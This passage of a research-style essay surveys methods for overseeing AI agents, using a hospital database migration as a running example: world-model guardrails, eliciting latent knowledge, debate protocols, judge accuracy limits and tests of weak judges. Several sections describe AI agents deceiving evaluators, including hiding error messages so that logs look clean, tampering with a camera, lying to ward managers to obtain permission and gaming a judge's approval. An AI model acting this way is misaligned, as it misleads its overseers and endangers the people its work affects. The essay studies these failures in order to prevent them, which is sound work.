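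"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would give if they worked. World models run from level 0, where assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. Specifications run from none at all to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. A language-model judge that reads a plan and applies written principles ranks near the bottom on both scales. It has no explicit world model, and a specification "expressed in natural language but interpreted by a black-box AI system" is level 2 of 7.

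Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a weak model gives a weak guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of 500 steps, that probability is at least about 61 percent. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must itself be predicting the world well, so good enough models are possible. Their argument shows that an adequate model could exist, but the hospital needs one it can inspect.

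*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) has the same aim. It proposes agents that refine a predictive model through experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it that formal tools can check. The paper describes a research direction, and the results it cites, such as learned models with measurable abstraction error, are far from predicting what nurses will do with an outdated screen.

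The third proposal addresses the worry that a good predictor might have aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. A world model generates theories from data, and a second network, the inference machine, uses them to answer questions with probabilities. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would cause a given harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold that people choose. Bengio and colleagues expect errors because computation is finite, so they would put a confidence interval around each probability and apply a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. Since a published forecast can change what it forecasts, they would also ask for predictions about a hypothetical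 world in which nobody acts on the answer.

A guardrail of this kind simplifies the formula in a way that can give bad results. If "harm" meant any failed migration, a 5 percent threshold would block the gradual plan, which fails 10 percent of the time, and allow the one-night plan, whose true failure rate is 3 percent. The threshold gives sensible results only if someone first defines the harm as a wrong dose, and choosing that definition is a form of outcome scoring.

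*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the proposal into a formal argument. Its central requirement is consequence-invariant training, meaning that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Unlike a policy in RLAIF, a predictor trained to fit a fixed body of data is not rewarded for a judge's approval. The paper argues that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible ones, because causing serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate that harm in a coordinated way across many answers. Under stated assumptions, it proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

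The guardrail in this version compares an action with doing nothing. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the chance of a wrong dose were 0.5 percent with the old database left alone and 3 percent under the one-night plan, the odds of a wrong dose would be about six times as high under the plan, an excess of 1.8 in log-odds. The system withholds its answer when the excess is above a set limit.

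None of this would prevent the hospital judge's mistake. The argument does not cover honest errors caused by too little data or computation, and it measures safety against what a reasoner with the same data would conclude, so the guarantee does not cover hazards missing from the data. The paper also specifies what the step that sorts the training data must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, states the same limits and describes experiments to test the assumptions only as proposals. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the original proposal also never defines the scope of the world model, which leaves unclear whether the model must include people's social and mental lives, as it would have to for a hospital.

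### Who supplies the prediction

If the judge supplies its own *P*, the split does little more than make the estimate visible. It assumes that the judge can forecast from the plan's text, and that the text does not sway the forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) shows formally why the second assumption fails in ordinary training. An evaluator who scores an output straight after reading it relies on beliefs about the future that the output has just helped to form. If the words "verified backup" lower the judge's estimate of failure from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, the policy gets a higher reward even though the judge's values have not changed.

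Liang and colleagues avoid this by training on outcomes simulated by a world model whose internal state does not depend on what the policy wrote. For the hospital, the separation can only be partial, because a predictor needs information about what the plan does. But it could be given the commands the agent intends to run without the agent's argument for the plan.

The policy may have a much better forecast, since it wrote the plan and may have spent hours in the old database. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect a capable policy to contain the relevant knowledge. It presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep succeeding when someone changes the mechanisms around them. A thermostat is not such an agent, because it controls the temperature only while the heating works as usual. An agent that can handle these changes must have a model of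 what causes what. If its choices are optimal throughout, an observer who knows its utilities can reconstruct that model from the choices.

The idea behind the theorem can also be used to estimate a single probability. Suppose the hospital keeps every other value fixed and raises the stated penalty for a failure until the policy switches plans. If the policy abandons the one-night plan when the penalty reaches about 155, it is acting on a failure probability of about 3 percent, because 12 − 0.03 × 167 is roughly 7. But this assumes the policy chooses by the stated values. A policy that has learned to win approval would choose the plan its judge was likely to prefer, so its switching point would reveal the judge's estimate of the risk.

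Asking the policy would be simpler, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why that may not work. It describes the SmartVault, an imagined building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI contains a predictor that takes a sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People cannot follow the more complicated sequences, so they pick the actions whose forecast video looks good. Those actions might leave the diamond on its pedestal, replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the video correctly, but people see only the video.

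Christiano and colleagues would like to add a "reporter", a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two different reporters would fit this training data perfectly. One, called the direct translator, converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what is going on, but different answers when a plan is good enough to fool people. If the human labels contain any mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

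In the hospital example, a reporter trained on small migrations that engineers fully understood might be asked whether the prescriptions from before 2005 will load. A direct translator would answer based on what the policy found in the database. A human simulator would answer based on what an engineer reading the plan would expect, so it would say yes if the engineer expected the prescriptions to load.

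The argument shows that training could produce the bad reporter, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, under which a training method fails if anyone can describe one plausible world where it goes wrong. They think it quite plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer. They would also install more independent sensors, though they don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than a powerful AI can fool.

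The 2025 Scientist AI proposal gives a more direct answer. When a sentence X appears in the training data, the system records only that someone wrote X, and treats the truth of X as one possible cause of the writing, alongside the writer's motives. People can then ask for the probability that X is true. This is a good way to stop a predictor from repeating popular errors. It helps less with the hospital's question unless the variable labelled "the old prescriptions will load" represents whether they will load, rather than what engineers would say about them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that such a variable's meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence, because its wording cannot determine it.

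An independent predictor is not rewarded for winning approval, but it must be almost as capable as the policy, since anything it misses about the database becomes an error in the forecast. It can be slightly less capable because forecasting the result of one given plan can be easier than finding a good plan among thousands, just as checking a factorization is easier than finding one. A weak predictor can also be useful if it can recognize when its forecasts are unreliable. If it estimates that the one-night plan fails between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, the range includes the 1.2 percent at which the plans tie, so a cautious hospital chooses the gradual migration. However, the hospital would also turn down excellent plans because its predictor could not follow them, and this loss grows as the policy improves.

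### Tests of language models as predictors

*SafePred* (2026) reports a favourable test in which a language model guided a computer-using agent based on GPT-4o by forecasting the short- and long-term risks of its actions. On tasks with long-term risks, the agent complied with the safety policy in 100 percent of cases and completed 35 percent of the tasks. Without any guardrail, it complied in 93.2 percent of cases and completed 22.7 percent of the tasks. A generic defence also reached full compliance, but the agent completed only 2.3 percent of the tasks, so the main advantage of the forecasts here was that the agent completed more tasks safely. Compliance rose much more on a benchmark of short-term risks, from 54.8 to 97.6 percent, although prediction should matter most for long-term risks.

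In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four newer models as agents in simulated digital workflows and household tasks, with no forecasts, with forecasts as advice, and with forecasts that could block an action. In the digital workflows, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models, for example from 76.8 to 85.1 for Qwen3.5-27B, while advice lowered the scores of two. In the household tasks, blocking raised the rate of confirmed safe success for one model, from 20.4 to 33.0 percent, and lowered it for the other three. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens in the digital workflows and three times as many in the household tasks.

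The forecasts were a weak point. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs and found that the models could have high overall accuracy while missing many of the risky steps, because most steps are safe. The judge's 0.5 percent is the same sort of error. Safety forecasts also got considerably worse further into the future. Yu (2026) likewise concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors can also enter when a system observes, plans or acts.

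More surprisingly, the agents often did not use what the forecasts contained. When agents in the digital workflows consulted a forecast, they changed their action about nine times out of ten, but safety improved in at most a fifth of the cases that Zhao and colleagues counted. Corrupting the forecasts in controlled ways did not always remove the safety gains, so perhaps some of the benefit comes from making an agent stop and reconsider, whatever the forecast contains. These agents read forecasts as text and decided for themselves how to use them. The formula multiplies the probability by *U*, so a correct probability is always used. This is an advantage of doing the arithmetic explicitly, but it requires numbers for both terms, and somebody has to describe an outcome before it can be given a number for *U*.

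### Outcomes have to be described

The calculation for the one-night plan used two outcomes, success and failure. Suppose that in one successful migration out of twenty, the transfer silently drops the free-text notes in which doctors recorded allergies, and that this outcome is worth −60. The average value of a "success" then falls from 12 to 8.4. Even with the judge's optimistic 0.5 percent chance of failure, the plan is now worth 6.36, less than the gradual plan's 7. The error came from grouping two outcomes with very different values under "success", rather than from mispredicting the failure rate or mis-scoring a success.

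Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to be detailed enough to express whatever the specification is about. Someone therefore has to know that allergies matter before they can ask for a model that tracks them. Replacing "no patient comes to harm" with something measurable, such as "every record transferred", does not help, because a policy can game a measure just as it can game a judge. A policy scored on transferred records is not rewarded for preserving what the records contain.

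The best reply to this objection is that the description only has to include the details that could change the decision, and the scorer can ask for them. Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to question any part of the Scientist AI's explanation and get a more detailed one. A hospital also has years of incident reports, which would probably put allergy notes near the top of the list of things to ask about. Asking for details works fairly well for known kinds of harm but much less well for new ones, because the scorer has to think of the question and the predictor may have no word for the answer. Asking whether the migration was reckless doesn't avoid this difficulty, because "reckless" both describes and evaluates.

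### The means may matter

Suppose two agents carry out the same one-night migration with the same result, but the second got permission by falsely telling the ward managers that someone had checked the backup. The formula gives both actions the same value if *o* is the state of the hospital the next morning. Many people would say that the second agent did something worse, even if nobody was hurt and nobody ever finds out.

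One reply is to include more in the outcome *o*. Liang and colleagues define a person's utility over the whole sequence of states and actions after an interaction, not just the final state. If the outcome is the agent's entire history, it includes the lie, so *U* can count it and the formula still works. Scoring outcomes was supposed to be the easy half because a nurse can compare a late dose with a wrong one. But scoring a history means judging whether each statement in it was deceptive and how bad that was, which is close to the job the split was meant to simplify.

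The other reply keeps outcomes simple and adds rules about how an agent may reach them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a safety specification can express conditions that reward functions typically cannot, such as conditions on the order of events or on what would have happened otherwise. "Never switch off the old database before a pharmacist has signed off" is easy to state and check. A rule against deceiving the ward managers is harder, because it depends on what the agent knew when it made the claim. Rules also apply when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. If the old database starts corrupting prescriptions at two in the morning and no pharmacist is awake, an agent that follows the sign-off rule leaves it running.

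### The highest estimate is usually too high

A hospital that asks for twenty plans and chooses the one with the highest *V*(*a*) will tend to get less value than estimated, even if every forecast is honest and correct on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that each estimate is the plan's true value plus some error, so choosing the highest estimate favours plans whose errors happen to be positive. If three plans are all worth zero and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With a hundred such plans, it averages about 2.5.

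The disappointment shrinks as the plans' true values get further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of that paper's numbers, which came from a faulty simulation. When the three plans' true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

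The remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for plans of its kind, and to move unreliable estimates further. If *μ* is the average value of such plans, *s*² the variance of their true values and *σ*² the variance of the errors in the estimates, the best guess at the true value behind an estimate *v* is

$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(v-\mu)$$

when both distributions are normal. Suppose migration plans are worth 5 on average, with a variance of 4. The judge's estimates for gradual plans are quite reliable, with an error variance of 1, while its estimates for one-night plans have an error variance of 16 because they depend on rare failures. The estimate of 7 for the gradual plan becomes 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6, and the estimate of 9.94 for the one-night plan becomes 5 + 0.2 × 4.94, or about 6.0. The gradual plan now comes out ahead, although the judge has learned nothing new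 about the database. The author of a blog post also called *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) recalls publishing a similar Bayesian treatment a year after Smith and Winkler, so statisticians have had this correction for a long time.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change their order, so choosing the highest one is still right. The curse then matters only when somebody compares an estimate with a fixed limit, as a guardrail does. A guardrail that checks the safest-looking of a hundred plans will pass it too easily.

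The correction depends on knowing how large the errors are. The hospital can learn this from past forecasts for ordinary plans, but a policy in training moves towards plans whose value the predictor overestimates. The errors on those plans will be larger than the errors on ordinary ones, so the correction will be too weak.

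## Mathematical results on what a weaker judge can verify

An independent predictor for the hospital would have to be almost as capable as the policy. Results from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, are more encouraging for weak supervisors. A weak checker can verify the claims of a much stronger, untrusted system if it can ask the system questions.

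Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, a friend who can see them can always answer correctly. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting twenty answers in a row right. After twenty correct answers, she can be nearly certain that the colours differ. This is an interactive proof, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful prover, choosing the questions so that a true claim survives them and a false one almost certainly does not.

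A verifier works in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that such a verifier, by questioning a prover of unlimited power, can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. These problems form the class PSPACE. A program with only 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it has to repeat itself, so the class includes some extremely long computations.

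Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain that this theorem does not apply directly to the outputs of AI systems because it needs a mathematically exact definition of a correct answer. To find out whether a reply was tactful, for example, a developer can only ask a person or a judge, who has no formula for anyone to inspect. The theorem is false when the verifier depends on such a source. The verifier can still succeed if two provers compete, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

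### A debate about prime numbers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave to experiments.

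To study the game mathematically, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and gave the two debaters, Alice and Bob, unlimited computing power. Without a debate, *H* can settle only the questions it can work out alone. If Alice may offer a solution *x* for *H* to check, it can also settle problems such as factoring, where checking is easy and searching is hard. If Bob may then reply with an objection *y*, Alice can win on a question *q* exactly when

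$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

which means that she can make some statement that survives every objection. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every" to the formula and, as far as anyone knows, brings harder problems within the judge's reach. The theorem covers debates in which the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both sides leads to the right answer.

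A debate can be short even when the complete case for an answer is enormous, because it follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The correct answer is 18, but Alice says 19. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, she splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

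| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 49–50, 0 in 51–52 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 | 49 is prime, 50 is not |

The judge has done a few additions and now only has to check whether 49 is prime. It is 7 × 7, so Alice loses. Splitting her total differently would not have saved her, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too. If she had said 18 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to point to. A debate about the primes up to a billion would take thirty rounds instead of six.

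The same method could help at the hospital. Alice claims that every old prescription will load, Bob names one from 1998 that won't, and the judge checks whether that record loads. The judge needs an accurate view of that record and an opponent who can find it, but does not need to understand the database.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob named, one gives Alice's result for it, and two give the inputs. The paper also proves that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of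 bits the judge must read grows at most logarithmically with the problem's length.

That paper, like the original theorem, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, the limit comes from the models' ability rather than the supervisor's weakness.

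### Debaters with limited computing power

In the table, Bob knew which half was wrong because he could count the primes in each. For a large enough range, no real system could do that, and Alice could tell a lie that an honest but limited Bob had no time to refute. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" fixes this by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument step by step, so that Bob only has to find a bad step. The honest side then wins with a polynomial amount of work, not much more than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

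The judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. If a language model drafted a contract, for example, a human rater would read a few disputed sentences, and the number would be the same for a ten-page contract as for a thousand-page one.

A second repair stops Alice from choosing the outcomes of random steps, which the original protocol lets her do when she simulates a process. Each toss in a run of thirty heads is plausible, but the whole run is a one-in-a-billion event. A forecast of the hospital's first night could mislead in the same way, by combining many small pieces of good luck that are each believable. In the repaired protocol, Alice states the probability for each step, and both debaters contribute a random number. The sum of the two numbers decides the outcome, so neither debater can control it alone.

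The protocol also treats human judgment as random, since raters disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a model that reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods. Alice estimates that three quarters of raters would call one study flawed. If Bob challenges her estimate, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to her estimate.

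This is efficient only if small changes in the raters' probabilities cannot change the conclusion much. If a shift of δ in each probability can shift the final result by at most *K*δ, the number of times the judge has to consult raters grows with *K*². This number does not grow with the length of the argument, but with the constants printed in the paper, it runs to millions even when *K* is 1. The theorem therefore describes how the number grows, but does not estimate how large it would be in a real debate.

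The larger drawback is that the full argument must exist in a form that a patient person could check from beginning to end, even though nobody will. A coding agent would have to document why each piece of its program works. If the policy chose the gradual migration from a general impression of thousands of records, it might have no such argument.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the two sides expanded only the part they disagreed about, and making Alice write out everything loses that advantage. But debates that expand only the disputed part have their own weakness. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate Update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

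The usual example relies on the fact that a fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, while nobody knows a fast way to factor a very large number. Suppose *x* is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, and Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows from the fast test that *x* is not prime, but to tell which claim is false he would have to factor *x*. He can only guess, and Alice splits whichever interval he picks into ten more. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 300 rounds, so he has practically no chance of ending up at the factor.

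Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so her answers can't reveal it. The judge can't rely on Bob's word alone that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and she earns a reward if she is right. They repeat this on the claim she picked, and in the last round human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

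In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten intervals a 90 percent chance of containing no factor while being certain that exactly one contains a factor. If Alice picks an interval at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is. Bob therefore avoids losing on average without finding the error, and the paper proves that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can always do this.

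To be sure of winning, an honest prover must be able to answer every smaller question in her own breakdown of the problem, even if her conclusion is true. The breakdown must also be stable, meaning that if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

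The other extreme is a claim that fails if any one of its parts fails. If the one-night migration is safe only when all 400 batches of records load correctly, ρ is 400, and an error rate of one in a thousand per batch could mean a 40 percent chance that the conclusion is wrong. Small error rates can also overturn claims about rare failures. Suppose every prescription in a large trial loads, and Alice argues from this that no more than one old prescription in a hundred fails to load. Mistakes in just over one percent of the trial results would overturn her conclusion, so ρ is about 100. The hospital cares most about claims about rare failures, since the one-night plan is better only if it fails less than about 1.2 percent of the time.

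Alice loses, even if she is right, when she can find only unstable breakdowns. The estimator's side of the guarantee does not need stability, so the protocol fails by rejecting good arguments, which is usually better than accepting bad ones. The reward for honesty also shrinks quickly as ρ rises, so a developer would need on the order of ρ*ᵈ* debates of *d* rounds to get a useful training signal. For three rounds, that is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100. Bob's extra computation contains a factor of 2³*ᵍ* for *g* smaller claims per round, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to use few claims in each breakdown.

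The guarantee is also new, and an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's coauthors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem shows only that training would push the prover towards correct answers on most questions. It does not guarantee that the judge will identify the right side in any particular debate.

### What the transcript leaves out

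In all of these debates, the judge eventually sees the thing in dispute. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays covered. The evidence a judge is shown sets an exact upper limit on how well it can do, and that limit is the same for every judge shown the same evidence.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical result from statistics to state it. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of good cases that the judge accepts and the share of bad cases that it rejects. A judge that tosses a coin scores one half. The total variation distance, TV, measures how differently good and bad cases look. It compares how often any chosen group of transcripts turns up among the good cases and among the bad ones, and takes the largest difference it can find. TV is 0 when good and bad cases produce identical transcripts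 in identical proportions, and 1 when no transcript could come from both. For a judge that reads one transcript,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}$$

Any judge can be described by the set of transcripts it accepts. Its balanced accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the shares of good and bad cases it accepts. Total variation distance (TV) is by definition the largest that difference can be, so the best possible balanced accuracy is one half plus half of TV.

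Suppose the hospital's agent attaches a log of its rollback test to some of its plans.

| What the judge sees | Share of safe plans | Share of unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 60% | 30% |
| Partial log | 30% | 40% |
| No log | 10% | 30% |

The largest difference is 30 points, for complete logs, so TV is 0.3 and no judge can score above 65 percent, even with a smarter model, more votes from the same judge or a better prompt. A judge reaches 65 percent by accepting the plans with complete logs and rejecting the rest. This rule accepts 60 percent of the safe plans and rejects 70 percent of the unsafe ones.

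Xu divides the distance between a judge's score and a perfect one into three parts. Suppose the hospital's judge scores 55 percent, which is 45 points short of perfect. It loses 35 of those points because the transcripts lack the necessary information, so no judge could score above 65 percent from them. Suppose this judge also does not know what a complete log should contain, so it can only tell plans with some log from plans with none. The best possible score for a judge with this limitation is 60 percent, so missing knowledge accounts for another 5 points. The judge loses the last 5 points by failing to use signal that it could have used. Teaching the judge about logs would help with the missing knowledge, and better instructions might help with the unused signal. To recover any of the 35 points, the hospital would have to show the judge something else, such as the result of a trial run.

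Debate can raise the best accuracy any judge could reach, because a critic can add evidence to the transcript, such as the one record that fails to load. Training against the judge can lower it if the policy learns that complete logs earn approval and produces them for safe and unsafe plans alike. The total variation distance (TV) between the two transcript distributions then falls towards zero, and even the best possible judge ends up guessing.

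### Rewarding what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In its model, a person compares two records of an agent's work, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers the record that seems better on average under that belief. Standard training treats these preferences as accurate and produces the policy whose work looks best to the evaluator. The model does not require a human evaluator, so it applies equally well to a language-model judge that reads an agent's log.

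Lang and colleagues define two ways such a policy can go wrong compared with the policy that does the best work. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the policy's work by more on average, and the policy looks better than the best one. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the policy's work by less, but the work is worse. An example of overjustification would be an agent that spent half the night printing proof of every transferred record and so finished after the morning round had begun. They prove that when each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures.

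In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and a failure without one is worth −5, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. An agent that leaves the messages on produces an average value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and an agent that suppresses them produces 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5.

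A successful installation appears in the log whether or not the agent suppresses error messages. If the log is empty, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, an empty log looks like a loss of only 0.5. Suppressing the messages then seems to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, more than the 2 that honest logging earns, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. Honest logging would score higher only if the evaluator put the chance above 40 percent.

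Before training, a judge might reasonably have put the chance that an empty log hid a failure at 10 percent, but after training every empty log hides one. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy it was evaluating would not be fooled, but a frozen judge keeps the suspicions it started with.

One remedy is to model what the evaluator can and cannot see and correct for it. In three of four small simulated cases, training that did this found the best policy when standard training had not. This remedy cannot always work, because some feedback does not contain enough information to identify the true reward function. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent turned off the error messages, so the evaluator's choices cannot show how much they would mind the messages being off. Even with unlimited data and a perfect model of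 the evaluator's beliefs, a reward function that hugely favours successes with the messages off fits the feedback as well as the true one does.

### Which results apply to value judgments

The results about missing information apply to value judgments with little change. Lang and colleagues assume an evaluator with a limited view and fixed values, which it never has to justify. A nurse who knows exactly how bad a wrong dose is will still reward an agent that hides one. The TV bound first needs someone to sort cases into good and bad. Two people who disagree about which plans are acceptable would sort them differently and get different ceilings, but the bound would apply to both.

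The debate theorems depend more heavily on the final step. If a debate ends by asking whether two weeks of double entry is preferable to a slight risk to patients, no calculation can check the judge's answer in the way that multiplying 7 by 7 checks the verdict on 49. The proofs treat the judge's answer to the last question as correct by definition in both cases. For a value question, they therefore guarantee only that the debate's outcome agrees with the verdict that the judge's own small judgments, taken together, would add up to. If those judgments are consistently biased in one direction, the debate will reproduce the bias. The doubly-efficient and prover-estimator papers both leave errors of this kind as an open problem.

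Some value questions have no single answer for the judge to give. The caffeine protocol could establish that 60 percent of raters would call it reckless to skip the rollback test on old records. That is useful to know, but it doesn't settle whether those raters are right.

Debate also needs a question that can be divided into parts. The number of primes in a range is the sum of the numbers in its two halves, and expected values add up in the same way. If Alice says that the gradual plan is worth 7, Bob can dispute one of the numbers behind that total. Disputing the 10 percent chance of failure leads to records and trial runs, while disputing the −20 points for a failure leads to a narrow question about how bad a few messy weeks would be, which ward staff can answer at least as well as any engineer. This is the strongest argument for using debate on actions that mix facts and values, but both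 sides must accept the formula first. The parts of a verdict such as "reckless" have to be weighed together, and no formula combines them. Irving and colleagues say that debate handles separate considerations perfectly when something as simple as addition combines them, but that it is unclear whether debate gives the right result otherwise.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments, and most value judgments are imprecise. If one plan is better under every sensible ranking of a late dose, a confused ward and an annoyed pharmacist, a debate could establish that even with a fairly crude judge. But if a slight change in how the judge rates one of these problems would reverse the verdict, the prover-estimator protocol would probably reject the argument for either plan.

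Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and a judge that starts with the wrong moral view may not be persuaded by a good objection. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are often biased and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. Most experiments have used other subjects, because researchers need to know the right answer to score the judge. For instance, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used code and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They call the extension to subjects without checkable answers a hypothesis that needs further work.

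## Tests of weaker judges on fixed answers

The easiest way to test whether a weak judge can assess a stronger model is to choose questions with an answer key, collect the stronger model's answers and count the judge's mistakes. Nobody trains the stronger model on the verdicts, so its answers don't change in response to them. The first tests of this kind used people as judges.

### What the human judges already knew

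Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an experiment now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the results. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone will be in once models surpass experts, except that experts can still check the answers.

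Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. The participants credited their success to cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On questions testing factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The same pattern appeared in a replication. It is consistent with people answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

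That strategy can outscore both the person and the model even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100, and the model gets 75 percent right both on those questions and on the rest. The person answers the 20 and copies the model on the other 80, getting 60 of those right. The team scores 80, five points above the model. If the model gets 98 percent right, the same strategy scores 98.4, only 0.4 points above the model.

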